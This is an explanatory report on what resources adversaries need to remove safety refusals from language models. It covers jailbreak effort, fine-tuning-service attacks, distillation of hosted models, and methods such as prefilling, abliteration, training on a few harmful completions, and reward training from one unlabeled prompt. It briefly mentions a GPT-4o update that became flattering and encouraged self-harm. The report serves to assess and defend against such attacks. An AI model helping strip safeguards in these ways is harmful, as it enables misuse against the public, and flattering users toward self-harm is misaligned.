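# What an Adversary Needs to Remove Safety Behavior from an AI Model

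## Where safety behavior sits in a model and what an adversary can hold

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. These refusals are the model's safety behavior. Other people can remove this behavior, either on purpose or by accident while adapting a model to their own business. How hard this is depends on what they have to work with and how the model was trained to refuse.

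### Knowledge first, refusals later

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well, which requires it to learn grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model contains extensive knowledge of chemistry and computer science and has little tendency to refuse requests. Most refusals come from the second stage, post-training, in which developers give the model examples of good answers and reward or penalize the answers it produces.

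Few companies publish how much of a model's training concerns safety, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training a model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, of which refusals filled only a small part. In the first post-training step, 86,224 of 2,253,916 prompts concerned safety, a little under 4%. In the second, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, 11,881 of 200,000 did, or about 6%. The third step rewarded good work in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, with no separate category for safety. When the team added safety examples to a small trial mix, using an earlier model, the score on a general knowledge test went from 52.4 to 53.8 and on a mathematics test from 74.6 to 74.2, so learning to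 refuse left the model's knowledge roughly unchanged.

The second stage may not stay short. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, rises with total computing power, from about 20% to about 28% over the range of small models it covers. But that extra training goes into reasoning, so it doesn't necessarily make refusals harder to remove.

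If a model learns knowledge first and refusals later, it might store the two in different places. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They gave a model a true statement and a false one, copied the model's internal state at a single point from the first run into the second, and checked whether the verdict flipped from false to true. If it did, that point helped to carry the fact. They repeated this across the whole network to map where facts are stored, for both a base model and its post-trained version. The two maps were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 or more on every set of facts for one 8-billion-weight model, but the internal signal that goes with refusing differed between the two versions. The facts were simple ones, such as which country a city is in, and post-training did create some new ways of representing them. Still, this is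 about the most direct evidence available that developers add refusals on top of existing knowledge.

So removing refusals need not teach the model anything. Someone who suppresses the refusal to a question about a toxin doesn't have to supply the toxicology. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure how little an adapter has to add. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

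$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program includes any training data or extra weights it relies on. On school mathematics, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, brought the largest of them to 72.2%. Critics of the idea that post-training only brings out existing knowledge had pointed out that reaching a model's *best* performance can take far more, and they have a point: one base model stopped improving on the same test only at around six gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, not refusals. They do suggest a use in safety, though. Subtract $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ from the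 length of the shortest program that works *without* the model, and the difference is what the weights contribute to a dangerous task. If it is small, releasing them gives little away.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traced much of the effect of safety training to the first few words of a reply. Even a model with no safety training gave fewer harmful answers when its reply began with a refusal, because text that opens with "I cannot" rarely goes on to comply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects studies that tie safety behavior to specific components inside the model. One study tied it to 50 attention heads (components that move information between words) in one model family, another to about 5% of neurons, and a third to a single neuron whose manipulation was enough to bypass refusals.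 *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds theoretical work on why further training tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained behavior, and proposes starting safety training during pretraining instead.

In the models that researchers have examined, refusal is separable enough that someone can suppress it and leave most of the model's knowledge intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added to an unchanged base model. The localized components were found in particular model families under particular attacks, and they do not establish that post-training changes only style.

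### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Refusal training builds a safeguard into a model's weights. A company that serves the model to the public adds other safeguards outside the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system can include filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. The company can also verify account holders' identities, keep logs and close the accounts of users who break its rules. Developers now layer these measures so that one failure does less damage, a strategy that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defense-in-depth.

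The outer layers work only while the company runs the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch off the filters published with it. The developer also can't see what users do or take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Any remaining protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights or come from what the model never learned.

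A second distinction is between evading a safeguard and removing it. A user who finds a wording that the model doesn't refuse has evaded the safeguard. The model is unchanged, so it still refuses the next user, and the provider can fix the gap if it notices. Someone who removes the safeguard has a model that continues to comply with ordinary, plainly worded requests. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) bases the distinction on timing, separating attacks during use from attacks by further training after release.

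The distinction between removing safety behavior and bypassing it is less clear for people who hold the weights. They can leave the weights file unchanged and alter the model's internal signals every time it runs, or write the opening of every reply themselves. Neither method removes anything from the model, but no one can stop them from repeating it, so for defensive purposes the effect is permanent. On a hosted model, these methods work only until the provider withdraws the feature that allows them.

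### What an adversary can hold

Methods for removing safety behavior differ mainly in the resources they need. The table lists these resources and splits data into three kinds because the kinds differ so much in how hard they are to get and how easily a provider can spot them.

| Resource | What it lets its holder do |
|---|---|
| Queries | Send requests, read the answers and learn where refusals begin and end |
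| Control over how a reply begins | Write the model's first words (prefilling), the part of a reply where refusals mostly happen |
| Fine-tuning service | Have the provider train a private copy of a hosted model on chosen data, subject to the provider's checks |
| Weights | Run the model anywhere without outside safeguards, read and alter its internal signals, edit it, copy it and pass it on |
| Gradients | Calculate how to change each weight so that a chosen output becomes more likely |
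| Labeled harmful completions | Show the model directly what complying looks like |
| Unlabeled prompts | Compare how the model handles dangerous and harmless requests, or train on answers that the model itself produces |
| Benign data | Fine-tune with nothing harmful for a filter to catch; refusals sometimes weaken as a side effect |
| Compute | Run and train larger models, and make more attempts |
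| Money | Rent compute, pay for a fine-tuning service, buy data or expertise |
| Skill | Choose a method, notice when it has damaged the model, and adapt to an unfamiliar defense |

People who test models often arrange access in levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three for outside evaluators: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Each gives more insight into the model, and more information from the developer, than the last. Levels work for evaluators because the developer decides what each one includes, but adversaries assemble their own resources. One might have ten thousand labeled harmful completions, plenty of money and access to a fine-tuning service, while another has an open-weight model, a single rented chip and no harmful data. Neither ranks clearly above the other, and a safeguard that stops the first may do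 nothing about the second.

An adversary who has the weights has nearly every other kind of access too. They can send unlimited queries that nobody logs, write the opening of each reply, and calculate gradients on any machine with enough memory, so they don't need a fine-tuning service. The weights do not provide data, compute, money or skill, and one might hope that lacking these would hold people back.

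That hope is weaker if the adversary can switch to a method that needs no training data or gradients. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines models whose developers had hardened them against harmful fine-tuning. It notes that adversaries will probably first try two less demanding methods, prefilling and abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. Both draw out capabilities the model already has, and neither uses gradients. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) likewise designs its defense against an adversary who has the weights and public editing tools but does no gradient training, and calls this the low-barrier route. Such tools also reduce the skill an adversary needs.

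Compute is also a weak barrier, at least for the models that researchers have attacked in public. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes to run and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data is a real bottleneck. An adversary can also use other people's work in place of nearly everything in the table. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation, and anyone who can download and run one needs no removal method.

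### What counts as successful removal

It is tempting to measure removal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with under attack. This can mislead badly, because crude changes to the weights can wreck a model's abilities along with its refusals. A better definition asks for the greatest harmfulness that an adversary can reach within a budget while the model keeps most of its ability. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $a$ for a method of changing the model, $H$ for harmfulness and $U$ for general ability. The adversary's problem is then

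$$\max_{a}\; H(a(\theta_0)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad U(a(\theta_0)) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,U(\theta_0).$$

Here $c(a)$ lists how much of each resource the method uses, and $B$ lists how much of each the adversary has. The method can't use more of any resource than the adversary has. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of its ability that the model may lose.

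To illustrate the second condition with invented numbers, suppose a model scores 70% on a science exam and complies with 5 of 100 dangerous requests. An adversary tries three methods that all fit the budget. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the altered model must still score at least 63%. The last column assumes that the model is right about dangerous subjects as often as it is on the exam.

| Version | Complies with, of 100 requests | Exam score | Competent harmful answers, of 100 |
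|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 70% | about 4 |
| Method A | 99 | 20% | about 20 |
| Method B | 90 | 66% | about 59 |
| Method C | 60 | 70% | 42 |

Method A has the higher attack success rate, but four out of five of its answers are wrong, and a user who could tell which ones would hardly need the model. The exam condition therefore rules A out, and B is the right measure of the danger. An evaluator who tried only A might see garbled answers and declare the model safe, which would be a worse mistake than overrating A for its success rate.

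This happens with real models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, set the permitted loss at 10% of a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that limit and searched for harmfulness alone, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Evasion can also make a model less useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found losses of up to 91%, with no apparent link between how often a technique got an answer and how good the answer was. These losses are shrinking as models get stronger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

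The 10% limit is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues do not require it for every attack. Someone who wants a model to write fraudulent letters loses nothing if the model becomes much worse at mathematics. If the concern is one specific harm, $U$ should measure the abilities that harm requires, for which a general exam is only a proxy.

The same formula also defines tamper resistance precisely. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines resistance relative to a threshold of acceptable harmfulness set by the defender. Resistance is strong if no amount of training pushes the model past the threshold, and weak if doing so takes more training than the adversary's budget allows. Casper and colleagues consider strong resistance unattainable, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defender can then only hope to raise the budget $B$ at which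 $H$ first crosses the threshold. Because $B$ is a list, no single number can express it. For example, a model might withstand a thousand dollars' worth of fine-tuning but lose its safeguards to someone with no training data and a free editing tool.

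## Adversaries without the weights: queries and fine-tuning services

Most people use a leading AI model through a chat window or a programming interface, while the model itself runs on the provider's servers. An adversary with this access can't change the model, so they can only use ordinary queries to evade its safeguards. Through a fine-tuning service, they can also have the provider train a private copy of the model to their specifications. A company with many accounts and a lot of computing power can use a hosted model's answers to train its own model.

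### What a bypass costs in expert time

Queries are cheap, but few people are good at finding gaps in a safeguard, so testers count the hours a skilled team needs to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on many topics. A technique that works on only one question is much less useful to an adversary, because a project such as building a weapon requires answers to many questions.

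The best public figures on the effort needed to jailbreak a model come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose red team attacks models to find their weaknesses. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the red team, reports a similar change in the time needed, from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models.

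How long an attack takes, as with those seven hours, depends on the subject. Davies reports that it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content, which suggests that developers have put most of their effort into a few subjects. An evaluator who hears that a model "held out for hours" therefore needs to know which subject was tested. Davies also found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Better protection came from engineering work on safeguards, but the team still got past every system it tried.

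The figures for 2026 show no clear rise. That spring the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against GPT-5.5 helping with cyberattacks. Its team developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. The team shares such findings with the companies, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes, and OpenAI updated its safety system several times afterwards. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six hours for cyberattacks and the five hours for biology measure different things, so they don't establish a trend.

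Expert hours may also become a poor measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once experts have built such a method, generating jailbreaks takes computing power rather than more of their time.

In any case these are specialists' hours. An amateur might need weeks to find the same gap, or no time at all if a specialist has published it. A draft severity scale from Anthropic takes this into account. The company wrote it in 2026 for bypasses of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. The scale has four parts:

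- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. On the last part, a public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Anthropic illustrates the first part with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same bypass rates zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. What an expert can gain from six hours of work therefore depends on what else is available.

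Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, so they give a dollar figure for expert work rather than a number of hours. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a new filter system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It was looking for bypasses that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reward reflects what a finding was worth to Anthropic, not what the finder spent to produce it or what a criminal would pay for it. Anthropic now takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs.

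People can disagree about whether a bypass has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* recounts that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Outsiders have little basis for judging such a dispute without an agreed measure of what a technique unlocks.

### What the provider can still do

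A bypass of a hosted model works only until the provider fixes it. The six or seven hours needed to find one would be little protection if it worked forever, but an attacker who wants continued access must keep finding new ones. If each bypass takes $h$ hours to find and works for $d$ days, continued access takes $h/d$ hours of expert work per day. At seven hours per bypass, that is about a quarter of an hour a day if each one lasts a month, and a specialist's full working day if the provider fixes each one within a day. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody publishes $d$. But the provider's speed in noticing and fixing a bypass matters as much as the strength of the original safeguard, and published tests measure only the safeguard's strength.

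A provider can fix a bypass by updating the filters around the model, without retraining it. After researchers reported a technique that worked on Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. That percentage applies to one known technique and is little evidence of how well the filters would block a new one.

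Filters also get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters are also designed to block routine security work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, and Anthropic plans to keep blocking it until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users. Defensive tasks like fixing known flaws and analyzing malware are supposed to get through, although some will trigger the filters by mistake.

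The provider can also close accounts and demand proof of identity. Identifying adversaries' accounts depends on monitoring, and closing them is a weak penalty for anyone who can easily open more.

The provider also decides what the interface allows. It can stop users from writing the start of a reply (prefilling), hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or withdraw the model. In June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return on July 1. Davies found that open-weight models, which no developer can suspend, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

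### Inside a fine-tuning service

Companies fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers in the company's style. A company using a fine-tuning service uploads examples and then queries the tuned copy, which stays on the provider's servers. These services attract adversaries because a successful attack removes the safety behavior from the tuned copy, so they no longer need a bypass for each request.

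The provider has a chance to intervene at every step.

Before a customer uploads any fine-tuning data, the provider knows the customer's account, payment method and past activity, and can refuse new or unverified customers. This works against casual misuse, but an adversary may be able to pose as a trusted customer. In its work on misuse, Anthropic has found people using stolen credentials that belonged to legitimate companies.

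**Screening.** The provider can read the whole training file, by machine or by hand, before training begins. A file full of labeled harmful completions is easy to recognize, and the provider can reject it and investigate the account. Some services also train by reward, where the customer supplies requests and a grader, a rule that scores the model's answers. The provider then has to inspect the grader too, because a rule that rewards harmful answers could teach the model to give them even if the file contains no harmful examples.

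The provider of a fine-tuning service runs the training on its own machines and doesn't have to show the customer the gradients. It can limit how much the model changes, and it could add its own safety examples to the customer's data. The customer can choose only from the options the provider offers, which rules out many methods available to someone who has the weights.

After fine-tuning a model, the provider can test it before the customer can use it. The provider can send it dangerous requests, compare its refusals with the original model's, and withhold it if it has become much more compliant. OpenAI's service has run an automated check of refusals at this point. Testing has an advantage over screening the training data because it examines what the training did to the model, however innocent the data looked. It also catches cases where a well-meaning customer's data weakened refusals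 by accident. But it covers only the kinds of request that the provider thought to include.

After fine-tuning, every query to the tuned model still passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can filter answers, keep logs and switch the model off. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a technical reference, lists commands for granting and deleting permission to use a checkpoint, a saved version of a tuned model. The checkpoint stays on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can end the customer's access to it. Filtering answers is especially useful because a filter can block harmful answers even if the tuned model no longer refuses to give them.

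On paper, then, an adversary has to get past five separate obstacles. In early 2025 the leading services put up far fewer.

### FAR.AI's tests of three services

In February 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, reported attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025, *Illusory Safety*). These were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would fine-tune for customers at the time. The researchers also attacked an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 70 billion weights, to see whether keeping the weights private had made a difference.

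For the hosted models, the attack required a customer account and a set of labeled harmful completions. The team measured the results on a benchmark of harmful requests in six categories. An AI judge recorded whether the model refused and, if it complied, scored how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. After fine-tuning, every model scored over 80% and rarely refused. The team also tried about a dozen jailbreaks on the same models without fine-tuning. Most raised the scores somewhat, but few came close to removing refusals.

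The attack also got answers in every category of harm. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, even the request that models refused most often was answered seven times, and the next most refused was answered 15 times.

One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when Murphy and colleagues read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers had become much worse. They instead reported a version whose answers they had read and found mostly detailed. The experiment is strong evidence that an adversary can remove refusals through these services, but weaker evidence about how much of each hosted model's ability survived, because the team did not report results on a general exam before and after fine-tuning.

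OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data, while Google did not block harmful data before training. Screening does not catch everything, and the final scores were above 80% at all three companies.

Murphy and colleagues argued that a simple filter on the tuned models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used, and none of the three companies had an effective one. They described their own attack as relatively primitive and knew of no defense that would guarantee safety against a better one. Still, an output filter would have raised the skill required, at little cost to the provider. They also advised companies to judge any model they offer for fine-tuning by what it can do without its refusals, which means testing for dangerous abilities both before and after safety training.

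### Who still offers fine-tuning

These results are almost two years old, and the largest of the three services is closing. OpenAI has shut its self-serve fine-tuning to one group of customers after another:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
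| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

The models on offer are old as well. A customer wrote in May, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reward-based fine-tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, along with customers' tuned versions. A copy of GPT-4.1 tuned on the last permitted day will normally run for eight days, though OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running longer. OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement.

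OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timetable, so it would be a mistake to assume safety was the motive. But it shows that a provider that keeps the weights can shut down fine-tuned copies of its model. If a customer stripped the refusals from a copy of GPT-4o in 2024 and no one noticed, that copy will stop working in January along with all the others.

Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI cloud service in May 2026, and business customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Both claims come from the blog of Tessl, a software company, and are weak evidence of what was available in December. The safety risk depends on which models these services include, since fine-tuning a small model from 2024 gives an adversary much less than fine-tuning a current one. It also depends on what each provider now does at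 the screening, testing and hosting steps.

A new customer with harmful data and no weights now has fewer fine-tuning services to choose from than in early 2025. But Tessl points out that OpenAI's decision does not affect the fine-tuning of open-weight models. Someone who loses access to a hosted service can download a model instead.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor that collects enough answers from someone else's hosted model can do the same without accessing the teacher's weights or altering its safeguards. The competitor then holds the weights of a separate model with part of the teacher's ability.

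In 2026, developers disclosed how large this had become. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested answers from OpenAI's models.

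In June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September the numbers were far higher. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
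|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns by intensity. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day, and its average was about two and a half times the rate in the June accusation. Either the campaign sped up or Anthropic got better at recognizing it, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

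To copy a model on this scale, an adversary needs thousands of accounts, a strong model of its own to train, and the chips and staff to train it. Most adversaries, including lone criminals, lack these resources. But if a copier releases the student's weights, they can use the student without doing the copying themselves.

The student mainly lacks safeguards. A copier who wants coding and reasoning skills has no need to collect refusals, and the filters, logs and account checks around the teacher stay with its provider. Anthropic concludes that its safeguards "do not transfer", and that companies have in practice released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. Releasing a model this way is the copier's choice, since the copier could train the student to refuse and put filters around it.

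Anthropic's research suggests that the teacher's own refusals limit the damage less than one might expect. If Claude won't answer questions about pathogens, the copier collects no such answers. But the research found that a distilled model can help someone toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over to them. A filter that stops every dangerous question would still let through the coding and mathematics problems that make a student more capable overall.

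Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter US controls on exports of AI chips to China. Anthropic attributes the campaigns using its own traffic and account records, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI's account broadly supports Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek. Only Anthropic's internal research supports the claim about what a student model learns from harmless exchanges. That claim deserves an independent test because a provider's choice of what to filter depends on it.

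Closing accounts has not stopped the copying. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Commercial resellers run such pools, and one managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts this way, which doesn't require an account that the provider could ban.

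Making the answers less useful to copy seems to work better. A model's written-out reasoning is the most valuable material for training a student model, so Anthropic now shows users a summary of it. It has also restricted what new accounts can edit in an ongoing conversation, and it requires proof of identity from suspicious accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, based on early evidence, that these measures had cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the data it counted was reasoning text, and that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times less of it than before.

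That is a large reduction, but it may not be enough. Anthropic had earlier found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A hundredth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be 1.5 million, and a tenth would be about as many as the three companies in the February disclosure collected in total.

People trying to copy a model's capabilities can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts on its Mythos models, which are not open to the general public.

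## How much training data removal takes, and of what kind

To fine-tune the refusals out of a model in 2023, an adversary needed a few dangerous requests with compliant answers written out. By February 2026, one request with no answer was enough for models of modest size. Ordinary harmless data can also weaken refusals, though far less predictably.

### Ten requests with answers

In the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on labeled harmful completions. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, covering 11 kinds of misuse that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that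 scored 5.

| Labeled harmful completions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5, the first ten examples caused almost all of the loss of safety behavior. Ten examples can't teach a model much about 11 kinds of misuse, so the training must mostly have released abilities the models already had. Qi and colleagues also pointed out that developers had used far more examples, thousands or even millions, to train the models to refuse.

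Both models are long obsolete, but later ones were no more resistant. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned ten models, including the OpenAI-hosted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on labeled harmful completions. The attack success rate averaged 97.3% and was at least 95% for every model.

### One request without an answer

For this method, an adversary has to produce or find written answers, and a provider that scans training files can recognize them. In 2025, researchers began to show that training by reward makes these answers unnecessary.

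In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful requests with no answers. The attack success rate averaged 96%, compared with about 85% after fine-tuning on the same requests with written answers. Training one of the models on only ten requests still produced a rate of 89%.

A team at Microsoft then reduced the number to one. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, named their method after Group Relative Policy Optimization, a standard technique that developers use to make models reason better or behave better. The model writes a group of several answers to the same request. A second model, the judge, scores each of them. Training then makes the better answers more likely, where "better" means better than the rest of the group. If answer $i$ gets the score $r_i$, and the group has the average $\mu$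 and the spread $\sigma$, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 2 and 6. The average is 2, so training favors only the last answer. That answer may be half-hearted, but training on it moves the model slightly toward complying, and the updated model produces the next group of answers. As the average rises, an answer has to comply more fully to beat it.

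Russinovich and colleagues had the judge reward answers that carried out the harmful request directly and in detail, whereas a developer would have it reward helpful and safe answers. The model writes all the candidate answers itself, so nobody has to write a harmful one.

The method was tested on 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion weights each. Five safety benchmarks measured the attack success rate, and six other benchmarks measured how much the model retained of its knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and ability to follow instructions. The overall score was the attack success rate multiplied by the share of its original ability that the model kept. The method averaged 81% when it trained on a larger set of unlabeled prompts and 79% when it trained on a single prompt. Abliteration, which edits the weights without fine-tuning, averaged 69%, and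 a method that deletes the weights most involved in refusing averaged 58%.

The comparison is a little uneven. The abliterated models were already published by other people, and a more careful edit might have scored higher. The deletion method couldn't run on five of the 15 models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, abliteration had the higher attack success rate on three of the five safety benchmarks. Training on one request did much better on the other two (93% against 70%, and 46% against 18%). On the second of these, answers that comply in tone but contain nothing useful earn little credit. Training on one request is therefore more consistent across models than the older methods, but it doesn't beat them everywhere.

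Its effect spread far beyond the training request. On a benchmark with 44 categories of harm, gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of requests before training and 93% after, with at least 60% in every category. To look for the reason, Russinovich and colleagues had another model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, rate how harmful 100 requests were on a scale from 0 to 9, before and after training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests got a lower rating. This suggests that the training changed how the model judges harm in general, although a model that has learned to go along with requests might also just give lower ratings.

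The method worked less well on images. The team took a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained it on 200 sexual prompts. The share of sexual test prompts that produced a harmful image rose from 56% to nearly 90%, and training on ten prompts had a similar effect. Results for violent and disturbing images changed much less, and less consistently. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the abilities that its refusals hide, whereas an image model may never have learned to produce some kinds of harmful images.

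How much these experiments say about the strongest open-weight models is uncertain, because those are many times larger than 20 billion weights.

The single request asked for disinformation that would alarm the public, though CSO Online's *Single prompt breaks AI safety in 15 major language models* (2026) wrongly called it "benign-sounding". Microsoft describes it as an unlabeled harmful prompt (one that comes without an answer) and as relatively mild, since it doesn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The distinction matters for defense because a filter for harmful requests could, in principle, flag this one but would find nothing to flag in truly benign data.

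### What takes the place of the answers

An adversary who trains without labeled completions instead needs a judge to determine what counts as compliance, a way to sample many answers, and more control over the training.

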